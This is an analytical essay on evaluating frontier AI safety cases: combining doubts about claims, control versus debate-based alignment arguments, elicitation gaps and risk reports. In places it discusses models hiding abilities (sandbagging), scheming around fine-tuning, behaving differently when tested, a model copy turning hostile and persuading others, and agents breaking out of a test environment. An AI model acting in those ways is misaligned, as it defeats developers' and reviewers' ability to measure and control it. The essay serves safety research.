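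A reviewer should be least patient with missing evidence that the developer could easily have collected, because the developer may have skipped the test suspecting a bad result. The reviewer can send the case back until the developer runs the test, though the result may be bad. A cybersecurity test could show that protections are inadequate, for example, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks AI companies are unlikely to reach sufficient cybersecurity within four years, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert views.

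If a claim depends on a research result that doesn't exist yet, sending the case back won't help. The reviewer can instead approve a narrower use that doesn't depend on the claim. For example, a developer without an exploration guarantee might still use a debate-trained model for mathematics, where a program can check the proofs.

When nobody knows how to test an assumption, the best response is to rewrite the argument so that it no longer depends on that assumption. For example, if skilled people plan the attacks in the model's place, the argument no longer depends on part of the elicitation premise. If the assumption can't be removed, whoever approves the system should state in writing that they are accepting it untested, so that nobody later mistakes the approval for evidence that it is true.

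Gaps in the evidence can also close or become easier to close, as the gap about obfuscated arguments did. The AI Security Institute had argued for starting work on safety cases long before anyone could write a full one, partly because listing the missing evidence would help set research priorities.

### How doubts add up

Suppose that the bank's control argument needs five claims and that together they are enough to establish its conclusion. A reviewer thinks each claim has a 2% chance of being false. (All the percentages in this part are illustrative.) The argument fails if any of the claims is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the doubts:

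P(the argument fails) ≤ 2% + 2% + 2% + 2% + 2% = 10%

The chance of failure is at most 10% however the doubts about the five claims are related, provided that the 2% figure for each claim is right. If the doubts are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and if the claims are always false together, it is only 2%.

Suppose the bank has no evidence for one of the claims, such as that its training drew out the assistant's real abilities. The other four doubts still add up to 8%, but the fifth could be anything up to 100%, so the sum no longer gives a useful limit on the chance that the argument fails. More evidence for the other four claims wouldn't help much, because the argument is at least as likely to fail as its weakest claim is to be false.

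The bank could still write 2% next to the unsupported claim. The total would go back to 10% and the case would look finished, but the bank would have learned nothing about its assistant. If the true doubt were 20%, the limit would be 28%, and if it were 50%, the limit would be 58%. It would be more honest to report "8% plus the chance that elicitation failed" without putting a number on that chance. The debate sketch similarly leaves boxes blank.

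A reviewer can detect an unsupported confidence estimate by checking how much the evidence changed it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes several measures for this, one of which is the logarithm of P(claim given the evidence) / P(claim before the evidence). If a test raised the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 98%, the measure is well above zero. If the reviewer was already 98% confident and the developer added no evidence, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, even though the final confidence is also 98%.

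#### From a failed argument to actual harm

The chance of a catastrophe can be lower than the chance that an argument fails, because a model that could get past its safeguards might never try. Suppose the bank's argument has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. If there is no risk while the argument holds, the overall risk is 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues use as an example of an acceptable threshold.

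Evidence that the model means well can therefore make a control argument more reassuring, but the 1% has to apply to the cases in which the argument has failed. The argument could fail because the model deliberately hid its abilities, and a model that did that is more likely than most to attack. If such cases made up the whole 10% chance of failure, and the chance of disaster in them was 50%, the overall risk would be 5%.

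A second argument for the same conclusion also helps, because the conclusion loses its support only if both fail. If a control argument has a 10% chance of failing and an independent alignment argument has a 40% chance, the chance that both fail is 4%. But if both depend on the same claim about elicitation, and that claim has an 8% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 8%.

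Doubts also add up when each AI system helps assess the next. Joshua Clymer thinks that, with a couple of years of careful research, developers might become more than 90% or even 95% confident that a superintelligent system was safe. Clymer's *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* outlines an argument in which people first establish that one AI system is trustworthy on a limited range of tasks. That system helps develop and assess a more capable one, which does the same for the next. If there were ten handovers and a 1% doubt about each, the total could reach 10%, plus any doubt about the first system.

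### Trying to measure confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five other researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tried this kind of arithmetic on a published template. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under this method, an AI developer builds a logically sound argument, looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

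The template by Goemans and colleagues makes an inability argument about cyberattacks. Barrett's team expanded a small part of it, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have to notice the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more. The researchers assigned seven probabilities: three for the evidence behind these steps, three for side-claims about whether that evidence is reliable, and one for the claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

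The seven claims had invented probabilities between 60% and 90%. The doubts about them added up to 150%, so the sum gave no assurance. Multiplying the probabilities gave a confidence of about 17%. With either method, a developer would need a probability of about 99.3% for each claim to reach 95% confidence overall. The researchers thought that this would be extremely hard to achieve for any of the claims, and a full safety case has many more claims.

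Only multiplying requires independence, although they list it as an assumption of both methods. A reviewer can therefore safely add up doubts even when the same staff or tests support several claims.

Both methods make a careful case look worse than a careless one, because each additional uncertain claim lowers the total. Buhl and colleagues, for example, break their debate argument into many small claims and name the ways each could be false. A control argument that treated elicitation as a single claim might score better only because nobody had listed the ways that claim could fail. The reviewer should compare the two arguments at a similar level of detail.

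Assurance 2.0 treats an unresolved defeater as more serious than a low probability. The defeater makes the probability of every claim it undermines meaningless, including the top claim. Under this rule, a reviewer should reject an unsupported 2% estimate instead of adding it to the other doubts.

#### Asking language models for the numbers

Barrett's team also looked for a way to estimate doubts that cannot be measured directly. They assigned expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and prompted each for a probability. They then gave each copy a summary of the group's answers and let it revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, the method's forecasts were better calibrated than human forecasts from the website Metaculus.

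The researchers then asked how likely eight objections to the cyberattack template were to hold. Seven answers were between 62% and 73%. The lowest, 19%, was for the objection that models could scheme and get around fine-tuning, which would also undermine elicitation in a control argument. If a reviewer accepted that figure and had four other doubts of 2% each, the argument's chance of failing would be at most 27%.

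But there is little reason to accept the 19% estimate. When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the answers had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the method is fairly consistent, though the copies could all share the same mistake. Forecasters can eventually check their predictions about next year's election against the result, but nobody may ever find out that a model successfully hid an ability, so the estimate puts a number on an assumption that still has no test.

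#### Which doubt should come first?

The same paper suggests that a developer first investigate defeaters that threaten the argument's logic or would force major changes. The developer then ranks the rest by adding the probability that a defeater is right to the gain in confidence from refuting it, and dividing by the effort required. In the paper's example, the objection that new attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or about 1.4. The objection that managers under pressure might not shut the model down scores about 0.85.

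Scoring doubts to decide which to investigate first is a reasonable way to plan a team's work, but it tends to postpone research problems. Suppose a doubt about elicitation has a 50% chance of being right, would raise confidence by 0.5 if refuted, and requires the maximum effort of 1. Its score is 1.0, so the team would investigate the doubt about unnoticed attacks first, even though refuting that one would raise confidence by only 0.08. A reviewer should check which doubts are still open as well as how many the developer has resolved.

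Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett's team cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the absolute values of little significance and recommend using them for comparisons. Buhl and colleagues would still prefer a real safety case to state its claims as probabilities instead of treating each as true or false. The numbers are most useful for finding the claim on which a decision depends. If changing one unsupported figure from 2% to 20% would change the decision, the reviewer knows where to ask for evidence.

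### Problems that neither argument avoids

Some gaps concern safety cases in general. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) set out open research questions about safety cases in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*. In a summary of their work, Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to specify the top-level claim, which notation works best for frontier AI, how to quantify confidence or how far arguments and evaluations generalise.

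How much each gap matters depends on the top-level claim. A small doubt about the bank's red team could defeat the case if the bank claims that no customer will ever lose money, but may be tolerable if it claims only that losses will stay below a certain amount for one month. Control and alignment arguments are only comparable if they make the same claim about the same use. The debate sketch covers one research agent in an isolated data centre, so comparing it with a control argument for a chatbot with millions of users would not be fair.

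Test results may not generalise to deployment, which is a problem for both control and alignment arguments. A developer can reduce the problem in a control argument by using the same safeguards in tests and in deployment, but can do less about it in an alignment argument because it can't choose every situation a widely used model will encounter.

### Do safety cases come too late?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI developers are writing safety cases at the wrong time. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases for finished models. Feakins and colleagues warn that these can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

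They also object to Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of building a model, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They criticise what they see as an implication that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, and suggest that it probably matters more as systems become more dangerous.

The proposed alternative is the usual order of work in safety engineering. Developers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, then record the remaining risk and have a named person accept it. For example, a company can't remove everything relevant to biological weapons from its training data, but it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards. Someone then has to take responsibility for what could still go wrong.

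This criticism affects control arguments more than alignment arguments. Control comes late in that order because its safeguards contain a danger that training may have left in the model. A developer could make a control argument without changing how it trains its models, so a reviewer should ask what the developer did to avoid the danger in the first place. Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch, by contrast, is about how to train the model. They describe it as the first sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its main evidence.

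However, developers can start a safety case before a system is finished. Buhl and colleagues describe a developer that updates its case throughout development, so that engineers can consult it when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing from a bank. Research agendas based on safety cases, like the one in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, can shape systems that have not been built yet. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 also call for safety documents before a developer continues training. These approaches answer the complaint about timing, as long as a bad result can still change the design.

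Earlier safety cases would not fill the gaps in the table, though. A developer that removes a badly designed training task can't calculate how much less likely its model is to scheme, the way an engineer can calculate how much more load a strengthened aircraft wing will bear. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer could accept the rest as residual risk. But those rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. A reviewer would need more evidence before assuming that the rate stays under 1% in deployment.

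British safety regulation requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning they can stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recognise that this rule is awkward for AI, because even a tiny chance of human extinction could seem infinitely serious. The rule is also hard to apply to an untested assumption. For example, nobody can judge whether another month of testing is worth the cost without knowing how likely a model is to be hiding an ability.

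### Should developers write safety cases at all?

Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports. *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* describes reports that would collect the evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and dangers that there isn't enough evidence to rule out. A report would not have to conclude how high the risk is. Independent experts would review it and check that the company had not removed important evidence.

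Greenblatt's main objection to safety cases is that writing one requires researchers to argue that a model is safe, which is bad for their judgement. The effect is worse if the company would go ahead even without a good case, because the researchers are under pressure to make the company look as responsible as possible.

Barrett's team shares this concern but recommends a different remedy in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The developer makes the strongest argument it can, while challengers inside and outside the company look for flaws. The paper cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. But the remedy only works if the challengers have enough access and time to do more than comment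 on the evidence the developer selects.

Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution about the format, but it doesn't show that a reviewer should consider only the argument that a system is safe.

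#### Who has to prove what?

*Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* discusses an obvious objection to Greenblatt's position, which is that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and a report that merely collects evidence might let them avoid doing so. If the evidence is sparse, a safety case leads to the conclusion that the company can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a risk report might conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

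Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases. Greenblatt also doubts that a failure to demonstrate safety would be persuasive enough to trigger strong action. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is some evidence against this doubt, because the company acted when it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities. However, the pause came only weeks after its agents had broken out of a test environment, so it doesn't show that a failure to demonstrate safety would have been enough without an incident.

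The burden of proof is also a problem for control. Greenblatt points out that outsiders don't know enough about how companies train their models to confidently rule out strong sandbagging. It is therefore unclear whether any company can demonstrate safety to outsiders without giving them much more information and access. If a reviewer rejected every case that left doubt about sandbagging, careful and careless developers might get the same verdict. The reviewer could at least distinguish between them with a report on which elicitation methods each developer had tried and how well those methods worked on models with known hidden abilities.

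Experts quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* disagree about how much effort safety cases deserve. Clymer says that thinking about them drew attention to rare failures that tests would miss, such as one copy of a model turning hostile and passing the argument that persuaded it to the other copies. But Clymer thinks risk reports are better in the near term because they take less work and are more politically realistic. Buck Shlegeris thinks researchers focus far too much on situations where companies would accept costly safety measures. An anonymous expert replies that companies want to release systems that may be unsafe, so they should have to explain why they think the risk is acceptable.

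A risk report can include a safety case, which Greenblatt would accept as long as the report also criticised it. The reviewer could then see the tree of claims next to the evidence against it, with each gap marked as uncollected evidence, a research problem or an assumption that nobody can test.

Greenblatt's concern about biased researchers applies most strongly when the evidence is that a team looked for problems and found none. A red team that hopes the safeguards will hold can stop looking too early, and so can a team testing a model's alignment. In a control argument, planting flaws and measuring how many the team finds gives some protection against this. A proof about debate is less vulnerable, because other mathematicians can check it whatever its writers hoped. But researchers who want debate to work may be too ready to assume that real research questions have stable arguments.
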